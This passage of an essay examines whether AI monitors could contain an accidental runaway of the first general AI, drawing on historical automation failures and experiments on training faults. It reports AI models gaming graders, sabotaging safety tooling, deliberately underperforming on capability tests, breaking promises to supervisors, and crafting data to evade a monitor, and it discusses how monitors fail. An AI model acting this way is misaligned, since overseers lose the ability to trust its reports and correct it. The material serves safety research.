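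In an accidental runaway, collusion between AI monitors may be a smaller worry than shared errors. Two monitors can miss the same fault because similar training data led them to classify it as normal. Rewarding them for reporting faults wouldn't help, since neither would detect this one.

### Would the first general AI have an equal?

All of these schemes assume that comparable systems exist. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this assumption with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They agreed that AI could transform the world but disagreed mainly about whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others.

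Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if early wins make later wins easier, if the winner can easily seize and defend a resource, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors depend on one another's products, copy one another or share technical standards. The origin of life seems to have had one winner, since no trace of any rival form remains. The gains from farming and industry spread more widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking out.

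He expected AI to follow the later pattern because he thought it would need a vast amount of learned content, which a community accumulates better than a loner. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without overtaking anyone.

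Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on a system's basic design and a few deep insights into it. An AI with the right design could learn what it needed from modest amounts of data. It would struggle to trade knowledge with AIs of other designs, because two systems that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect store it in different languages. The first AI to take over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against later AIs.

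They also disagreed about how much improvement a takeover would need. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. He considered that nowhere near enough and guessed that a takeover would require some twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky expected that an AI past the critical point would need only two to six to reach advanced nanotechnology. But Hanson was measuring something like economic output, and Yudkowsky the AI's own improvement, so comparing the figures does not settle which of them was right.

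Yudkowsky thought a runaway lasting two years, rather than a week, would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

Hanson's view of the role of content has held up better so far. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human text, and rival companies build them in similar ways. This makes the first general AI more likely to have near equals, but it also makes those systems more likely to share blind spots, and so less able to monitor one another.

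A small lead can also grow. Suppose a rival is three months behind when feedback makes the leader's research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival may speed up as well, but only then.

A similarly capable AI system also needs access to the AI it is meant to contain. A company might use its first general AI internally for months, and a competitor's system couldn't read that AI's actions unless the company opened its research records. The company could use its own older models as monitors instead, but those would be weaker and would probably share some of the new model's training. A trusted outside body might run monitors from several companies, which would add variety without exposing the companies' secrets to each other.

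Yudkowsky raised another problem that would remain even if Hanson were right about the lead. He wrote that it is easier to argue that AIs will not outpace one another than that all of them together will not outpace people. The AIs might then agree to leave slow and unproductive humans out of the system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by attacking people who were part of them. He also compared developers to owners of pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay for any harm. Developers might do this through insurance, and insurers who feared a large claim would demand tests. In Hanson's account, law and self-interest protect people as much as AIs watching one another do.

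### Can a weaker system watch a stronger one?

If the first general AI has no equal, its monitors will be weaker than it is. *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones but not the reverse. A narrow AI, such as LeCun's guard, may lack the breadth to understand what a general system is doing. If one agent is much faster than another, the slower one may not be able to respond at all.

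Yampolskiy defines monitorability as the ability to foresee a system's advanced capabilities and intervene before they appear, and he mainly argues that even an AI monitor could not do this reliably. Training can produce abilities that nobody tested for, such as GPT-4's ability to play chess. But a monitor that can't foresee every ability can still be useful if it catches harmful actions while they are small. His argument is strongest if the system's first harmful action is to disable the monitor, so the monitor has to run on separate hardware that the system can't reach.

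A system might also behave differently when someone is watching. Yampolskiy cites Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. In Stuff, two computer scientists at the University of Galway describe an AI example from 2025. OpenAI told a model that it would be considered too powerful for a task if it scored above 50% on ten questions. The model answered only four correctly, although it reliably did better in other settings, so a monitor that relied on the score would have underestimated its ability.

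There is also no theoretical guarantee that one AI system could catch faults in another. Yampolskiy cites a result by Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann that an observer cannot always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether it will obey a set of rules in every possible interaction. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can plant a hidden trigger in a model that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the code. These limits would apply to AI monitors as well as to people. But the first result concerns certainty in all cases, and a defence that catches 99% of faults could still be worth having. The second concerns sabotage, whereas nobody is trying to hide an accidental fault, at least at first.

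A weaker monitor also has some advantages. It can read a complete record of what a system did, take as long as it likes and compare the record with thousands of others. Similarly, an auditor can catch a fraud they weren't clever enough to invent. The stronger system's speed need not be decisive if it has to wait for approval before doing anything risky, such as changing training code or renting outside computers. However, this waiting slows the research that the company wants to speed up.

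James McDermott, one of the Galway scientists, is leading a project on debate among several AIs, overseen by a person. The hope is that a person who could not find a flaw alone may still recognise it when a rival system points it out. This would work better for catching a mistake in a calculation than for judging a plan whose dangers take months to appear.

Yampolskiy warns that a monitor intelligent enough to understand an advanced AI would itself be hard to understand and control, and that the two could drive each other to become ever more capable. Developers can reduce this danger by strictly limiting the monitor's powers, for instance by letting it read records and pause work but not write code, contact other systems or change itself. They can also test it by planting faults for it to find. If it found all of 300 planted faults, they could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer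 than 1% of similar faults. But they would learn little about how well it finds kinds of faults they had not thought to plant, which worry people most.

Yampolskiy is pessimistic, but he lists having AI systems monitor one another among the things worth trying, since it could add a layer of oversight even if it can't provide certainty.

### What would have to be true

For several AI systems to contain the first general AI, the following conditions would have to hold:

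1. **Capable monitors exist in time.** When the first general AI starts work, the company has monitors that can follow what it does, whether they are its equals or weaker systems with enough information and time.
2. **The monitors' misses are mostly independent.** The faults that all of them miss are a small fraction of the faults that any one of them misses.
3. **The monitors report what they find.** They flag faults even in systems built on the same model, and even if silence would benefit them.
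4. **The watched system can't defeat them.** It can't disable them, persuade them to ignore a fault, or behave well only when they are watching.
5. **They see everything that matters.** Their records include the programs that agents start and the outside computers that agents use.
6. **Alarms lead to action before the fault grows too far.** False alarms are rare enough that people don't learn to ignore them, and the monitors or the staff on duty have the authority to pause work.
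7. **People can check the monitors.** Tests with planted faults resemble real faults closely enough to show when a monitor has stopped working.
8. **The monitoring survives each new generation.** As the watched system improves, the monitors improve too, without inheriting its errors.

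## Accidents in older automated systems that outran their operators

Nobody can yet test those eight conditions on a general AI. The sixth, that alarms lead to action before a fault grows too far, has been tested in computer networks, power grids and stock markets, which have long run faster than the people in charge of them. Courts, regulators and companies have reconstructed some of the worst failures almost minute by minute. In each of the five failures below, the original error was small and nobody intended the damage.

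### The Morris worm, 1988

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on 2 November 1988 to show how weak security was on the early internet. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so each new copy checked whether the computer already had another copy.

According to the US appeals court that upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991, he feared that programmers would block his worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes" when it checked whether they already had a copy. He therefore had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes", but he badly underestimated how many visits there would be. Once most machines had a copy, every seven visits produced one more on average, so a copy that made more than seven visits before somebody shut it down produced more than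 one new copy on average.

The worm reached a large computer at the University of Utah at 8:49 p.m. By 10:06 p.m. so many copies were running that nobody could start another program. An administrator killed them all at 10:20, and about 20 minutes later the worm infected the machine again.

Morris saw what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard, who helped him send anonymous instructions for killing the worm. The worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late. Programmers at Berkeley developed initial countermeasures within about 12 hours, but cleaning up took days. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the internet, was originally a guess. The court put the cost at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each site.

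### The North American blackout, 2003

Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, froze. The company had no system to warn its operators of the failure, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the computer system automatically moved its programs to a backup server when the main server crashed. The frozen alarm program moved with them, and the backup crashed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m. and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked. The operators first told them about the missing alarms at 3:42 p.m. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a technical report by NERC, which oversees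 grid reliability, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the failure.

The operators had other clues. A neighbouring company phoned to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly shut off, but an operator dismissed the report because his own screens showed nothing wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and this feedback is how a blackout spreads. The staff considered fully restarting the computer system but decided against it because the grid already looked precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information for a while.

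At 4:06 p.m. an overloaded fourth line shut down, after which the failure spread faster than people could follow. By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had stopped and tens of millions of people had no electricity. The failure stopped spreading only when the failing region had separated from the rest of the grid and the areas that could balance their own supply and demand had stabilised. The blackout affected an area of about 50 million people, lasted four days in some places, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

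### The Flash Crash, 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes how an investment firm used a program that day to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 index of US shares. The program sold contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using several methods that took account of price and time.

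In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the economist Donald Marron blamed positive feedback, because the program's own sales raised trading volume and the higher volume made it sell faster. In a simplified calculation, suppose each contract the program sells leads to g contracts of trading in the following minute, including its own sale. The program then sells 0.09 × g contracts in the next minute for each one it sells now. This number is analogous to the reproduction number in AI research. The loop amplifies itself when the number exceeds 1, which happens when g is above about 11.

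At first there were enough buyers. From about 2:41 p.m., high-speed trading programs began selling the contracts on to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before, according to *The Five-Second Pause* by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Volume soared without more lasting buyers, but the selling program used volume to gauge how much more the market could absorb.

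At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers detected a spiral of automatic sales and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) calculates that they had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% over the next 23. The seller had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold more than half of its total while prices were recovering, but buyers had come back. One event can't show whether the low price would have attracted them anyway, but the timing fits the purpose of the pause, which was to give people time to look at the market and step in.

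### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its own orders. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop the faulty program, which cost it more than $460 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a technician who copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke customers' orders into smaller ones and used a running count of shares to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count elsewhere in its software without retesting Power Peg. The new 2012 software reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg.

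When the market opened, orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server. The function received no signal that it had finished, so it kept trading. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The program could act but received no information about the results, a problem Wiener compared to ataxia.

Staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., 97 automatic emails reported the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff did not act on them. Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw huge positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed its limit in under a second. Nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

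Engineers then looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a small file that helps the software recognise new attacks. The file made the software look for 21 inputs when it had only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's published analysis of the causes reports that its checking program had approved the file because that program was also written to expect 21 inputs. This kind of shared error is called a correlated failure.

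CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. The damage spread quickly because CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first, not because one computer infected another.

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again at each restart, before they could download the corrected version, so someone had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. It took about ten days to bring roughly 99% of the affected software back online.

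### Where the time went

The table measures the times to notice and to stop from the start of the fault, and the time to repair from the stop.

| Accident | Time to notice | Time to stop | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | A few hours | About 12 hours to the first countermeasures | Days |
| 2003 blackout | About 90 minutes | Nobody stopped it; the final cascade took 7 minutes | Up to 4 days in the US, over a week in parts of Ontario |
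| Flash Crash | The exchange's computers detected it | 13 minutes after the selling began | About 23 minutes |
| Knight Capital | Almost at once, after 97 ignored emails | About 45 minutes | The loss was permanent |
| CrowdStrike | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 10 days |

In the blackout, operators were slow to notice the problem, whereas Knight's staff saw theirs immediately but lost time tracing it. The slowest of the four parts of the time to unplug therefore differs from case to case, and a company that speeds up only one may still be delayed by another. Repair took longest where people had to visit many separate machines, and an escaped AI could require a similar clean-up.

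### Normal accidents and organisations that avoid them

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his account, the danger comes from two properties occurring together. Complex interaction means small failures can combine in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means each step quickly triggers the next, with little room to pause or improvise.

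The blackout fits this description closely. Besides the frozen alarms and the tall trees, an analyst at the regional grid coordinator had switched off a monitoring tool's automatic schedule to fix an error, then forgotten to switch it back on and gone to lunch. No single one of these failures would have blacked out the Northeast. The CrowdStrike failure was simpler, involving one bad file and an extremely tight connection to millions of computers, so Perrow's theory adds less to the explanation.

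Perrow also warned that safety devices make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail, as FirstEnergy's backup server did when it took over the frozen program. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tightly coupled ones need an immediate, rehearsed response. Knight needed the immediate response, but its engineers investigated instead of disconnecting the system.

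Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled. Their projects go wrong in surprising ways, but a failed experiment can usually wait a few days. If AI agents did the research, designed the next experiment and changed the shared code overnight, the work would still be complex, but people would have much less time to respond to failures.

High reliability theory starts from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power in the 1980s. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can halt landings. These organisations rehearse emergencies constantly, treat small failures as warnings of large ones, and in a crisis let the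 people who know most decide, whatever their rank.

In October 2011, Knight Capital accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected the system involved but, the SEC found, did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. This was a demanding test of Perrow's theory, since the military had strong reasons to be careful and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan found a series of close calls, along with organisations that had reasons to hide them, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Defenders of high reliability can reply that careful procedures may have kept the close calls from becoming accidents. Accident records alone can't easily settle the matter, because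 a pessimist can always say that the accident has not happened yet.

Writers on AI have drawn on both theories. Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018) that even narrow AI systems are prone to Perrow's kind of accident, because they are often opaque, tightly coupled and used in competitive settings. He expected large cascading errors to be inevitable, but thought that studying their causes could still make AI safer. Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2019) that people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation wherever mistakes could be catastrophic, and that organisations unable to achieve this should not use AI there.

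The makers of the first general AI would find it hard to meet Dietterich's standard. Carrier crews become reliable by landing aircraft thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. A company that automates AI research would be operating a new system each time its models improved, and its staff would have little practice with any of them. It could still copy some of the carrier crews' habits, such as letting any engineer pause the system without fear of punishment.

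### Brakes that worked and brakes that made things worse

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is the clearest example of an automatic brake that seems to have worked. The exchange had defined the warning sign in advance, and its computers acted on it without waiting for approval, identifying the firm that was selling, or deciding whether the sales were a mistake. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of such pauses, and the SEC worked with exchanges to introduce them for individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day, but that five seconds might not be enough if major news broke.

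Most of New England kept its power during the blackout, partly because automatic equipment quickly disconnected some customers to match demand to supply. The same method failed around Cleveland, where it cut about 1,750 megawatts after the surrounding lines had already gone out of service. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an investigator named Silverstein said the blackout would have stayed a local Ohio problem if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 megawatts of demand in time, which is less than the automatic equipment later cut there.

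Other automatic safeguards made the blackout worse. Relays disconnect a power line when they detect a fault, and some mistook heavy loads for distant short circuits. These relays worked as their settings required, and each protected its own line but pushed the load onto others. They disconnected thirteen important lines in less than five minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought that without them the overloaded lines might have held for another 20 or 30 minutes, possibly long enough for operators to act.

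Share trading went wrong in a similar way on the day of the Flash Crash. As prices plunged, many firms' trading systems shut down automatically, and staff elsewhere stopped theirs by hand. Each firm acted sensibly, but together they removed the buyers. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, briefly sold for one cent. The pause in the futures market avoided this because everyone stopped and restarted together.

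For AI, this suggests that halting one faulty agent may not be enough if other agents running on the same model pick up its work. AI developers have one advantage over grid operators, who can destabilise the rest of the grid by stopping a power station. Developers can usually pause a research model and keep its weights, so a false alarm wastes time and money but seldom creates a new danger. Once hospitals or power companies depend on the model, pausing it can also put people at risk.

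### How far the comparison with AI goes

The five accidents are good evidence that a trivial mistake can cause enormous damage before people understand it, even when they are competent and have every reason to hurry. They most resemble an AI accident in which the AI has a simple fault, like the badly written grader in the constructed scenario, and does not try to stop people from fixing it.

A sceptic can point out that all five accidents ended, most of them within a day, and that simple precautions would have prevented several. A second technician could have checked Knight's servers, and CrowdStrike could have tried its file on a few machines first. The cases are also famous because the safeguards failed. Nobody writes an official report about a faulty update caught in testing, so we can't use these accidents to estimate how often small errors escape.

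But the older systems lacked the abilities that make the runaway argument frightening. None of them pursued a goal. When the exchange paused trading, the program selling futures did not look for another market to sell in. The Morris worm came closest to resisting human intervention, because its one-in-seven rule was designed to defeat a countermeasure. But Morris had foreseen that countermeasure himself, and the worm could not invent a new rule when administrators found other ways to kill it.

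None of the systems improved itself. The worm's last copy was no better at spreading than its first, and Power Peg did not change in the 45 minutes after the market opened. Knight's engineers could not find the fault in time, even though it stayed the same while they searched.

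## Experiments on small faults in training

Unlike the programs behind those five accidents, a neural network changes throughout its training, so a small fault can keep altering the model until somebody stops the run. Experiments on such faults test premise 3, that the makers miss an error, and premise 4, that the error survives and grows. In most of them researchers planted the fault, so the results show what a fault can do but not how often one happens by accident.

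### A flipped sign

One of the best-known faults happened by accident in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of several continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards text that the reward model scored highly. A separate penalty kept the text close to ordinary language.

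*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced while the team was reorganising its code, that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would have rated worst. According to the paper, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from the original language model, and the text stayed fluent. The team had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent.

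The team was asleep during the training and noticed the fault only after the run had finished. The fault grew throughout the run, but anybody who read a single sample would have caught it. The team suggested letting any rater halt the training, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

The same project had another fault that was much harder to see. The team trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human ones 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the news. The model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from the posts and 98% from the news articles. The team suspected that raters could work quickly by mainly checking for copied text, and it failed to spot this during training. Nothing was wrong with the code, and the high ratings gave no reason to look for a problem.

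### From insecure code to wider misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a programming request with an answer that had a security hole and no warning about it. Afterwards the model misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. About a fifth of its answers to eight test questions were misaligned. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

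The team also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the insecure answers, but the users had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither misbehaved more widely in the original tests. The wider misbehavior therefore probably came from what insecure code implies about a programmer who slips it to an unsuspecting user, rather than from the code itself.

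Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and people are more likely to overlook subtle errors. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, even though a score gives a model far less information than a written example does.

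Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They concluded that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. In their account, training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious character, because such a character would give that advice, and the model then takes on the character's other behaviour too.

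Newer and larger models show the effect too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it tested, including a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) measured misalignment rates between 17% and 35% after training on bad data, while matching good data rarely caused any. The damage varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward.

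These faults may not have been small. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. Almost all developers would notice if three quarters of their examples were bad. The damage also took little retraining to undo. In the main test, about 120 examples of secure code cut the misaligned answers from a model with emergent misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after longer retraining.

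One reason may be that models tend to return to the habits they learned in their initial training, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes. This tendency would help remove a fault that a developer adds later, but it would make a fault in the initial training text harder to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* also argues that descriptions of AI in that text can make models better or worse aligned.

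### Faults that pass the usual tests

The easy cure looks less complete in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

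They also mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the test questions both plainly and with an instruction to put the answer into a small piece of code, as in the bad examples.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
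| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only with plain questions would conclude that the model was almost free of misalignment, even when 90% of its training examples were bad. Some misalignment still appeared in the code format when only 5% of the examples were insecure code, an amount that could more plausibly slip into a real training set.

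Retraining worked better than mixing. After retraining on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in the code format 0.41% of the time. This was about ten times its rate on plain questions but a small fraction of the mixed models' rate.

Developers can also try inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction telling it that it was malicious and evil. Without that instruction, the trained model behaved much better, but a harmless instruction, such as one to be direct and honest, could bring the misalignment back. Less misalignment remained when models trained on answers they had written themselves, which is closer to how AI companies use reinforcement learning.

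More clean data does not always weaken a planted fault. In the mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, misaligned answers in the code format became rarer overall as the share of clean data rose. But on some questions, such as what the model would wish for, they could be most common at intermediate mixtures. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixtures and concluded that chance did not explain this pattern.

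Developers screen training data before using it, but harmful data can look harmless. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a training set in which some of the harmful answers are summaries that leave out a passage's warnings. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude try to write data that would misalign a small research model without alerting an AI monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately tilted the test in Claude's favour, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, so the result shows a gap that an attacker could look for but an accident would hit only by chance.

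Looking inside the model may catch some faults that questioning it misses. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. But the researchers already knew which pattern to look for, and the developers of the first general AI might not.

### Cheating and pleasing the grader

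Unlike insecure code, which is an artificial fault, cheating can arise in real training. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests that check its code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model was given documents describing ways to cheat, then trained on real programming tasks that allowed them. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. Asked to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This is close to the failure that premise 4 describes, because a model that weakens the tools for finding faults makes it easier for its successors to inherit those faults.

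Later training on ordinary conversations made that model behave well in conversation, but it stayed misaligned in some other settings. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model that cheating was acceptable in training, substantially reduced the wider misalignment. By contrast, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on invented documents to change its beliefs did not protect it from the misalignment that reward hacking causes.

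Learning to cheat does not always lead to such broad misbehavior. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test for broad misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. It would do such things if the researchers told it that they were grading it and made the grader easy to see. A fault confined to graded work could still matter in automated AI research, which consists largely of tasks with scores.

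The model in that experiment seemed to aim at pleasing its grader more than at doing its task. This reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader acts like one that aims to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, some describing what the grader rewards and others what the model's users or developers prefer. They trained a second set of copies on the opposite preferences. If the model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences in both cases, it was probably seeking reward.

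The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known party, and it mostly identified the right one. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, even on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. The way the models resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

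In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish its task. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

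Before it learned anything from the documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to the 87% in the table. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which it could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

This is the clearest evidence that a fault can grow during ordinary training without anybody planting it. It comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was weaker and less certain in two of the four main programming tests. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their documents might change a model in unintended ways. The fault grew within a single model, so the experiment does not show whether the next generation would inherit it. Ordinary testing would probably not help much, because a model that pursues high scores can be expected to do well on tests of good behaviour too.

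Released models also show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Another Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

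Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to spread with further training, because tracking the grader's preferences earns high scores in many different settings. As a simplified example, suppose a run gives a model 10,000 chances to learn from a reward. If every task is of the same kind, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward all 10,000 times. If the tasks are spread evenly over 100 kinds, the trick can earn a reward only 100 times, but tracking the grader's preferences may earn one on every task. With the same computing power, more varied training could therefore favour strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking, even though developers normally add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

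### Whether the next model inherits a fault

All of these experiments concern a fault in one model, but an accidental runaway also requires a fault to pass from a model to its successor. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, provides some evidence that this can happen. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data never mentioned an animal.

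Misalignment passed on in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Screening could not help, because the data contained nothing a person would recognise as misaligned. But the effect generally occurred only when the two models started from the same or nearly the same weights, which suggests that the signal was in patterns that only a closely matched model could pick up.

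This limit matters for self-improvement. Training a successor from scratch gives it different starting weights, which should block this route. The route stays open if a company keeps improving one model, the shortcut that would make the development cycle much shorter. Cloud's experiments tested a single handover and do not show whether a trait would strengthen over many handovers.

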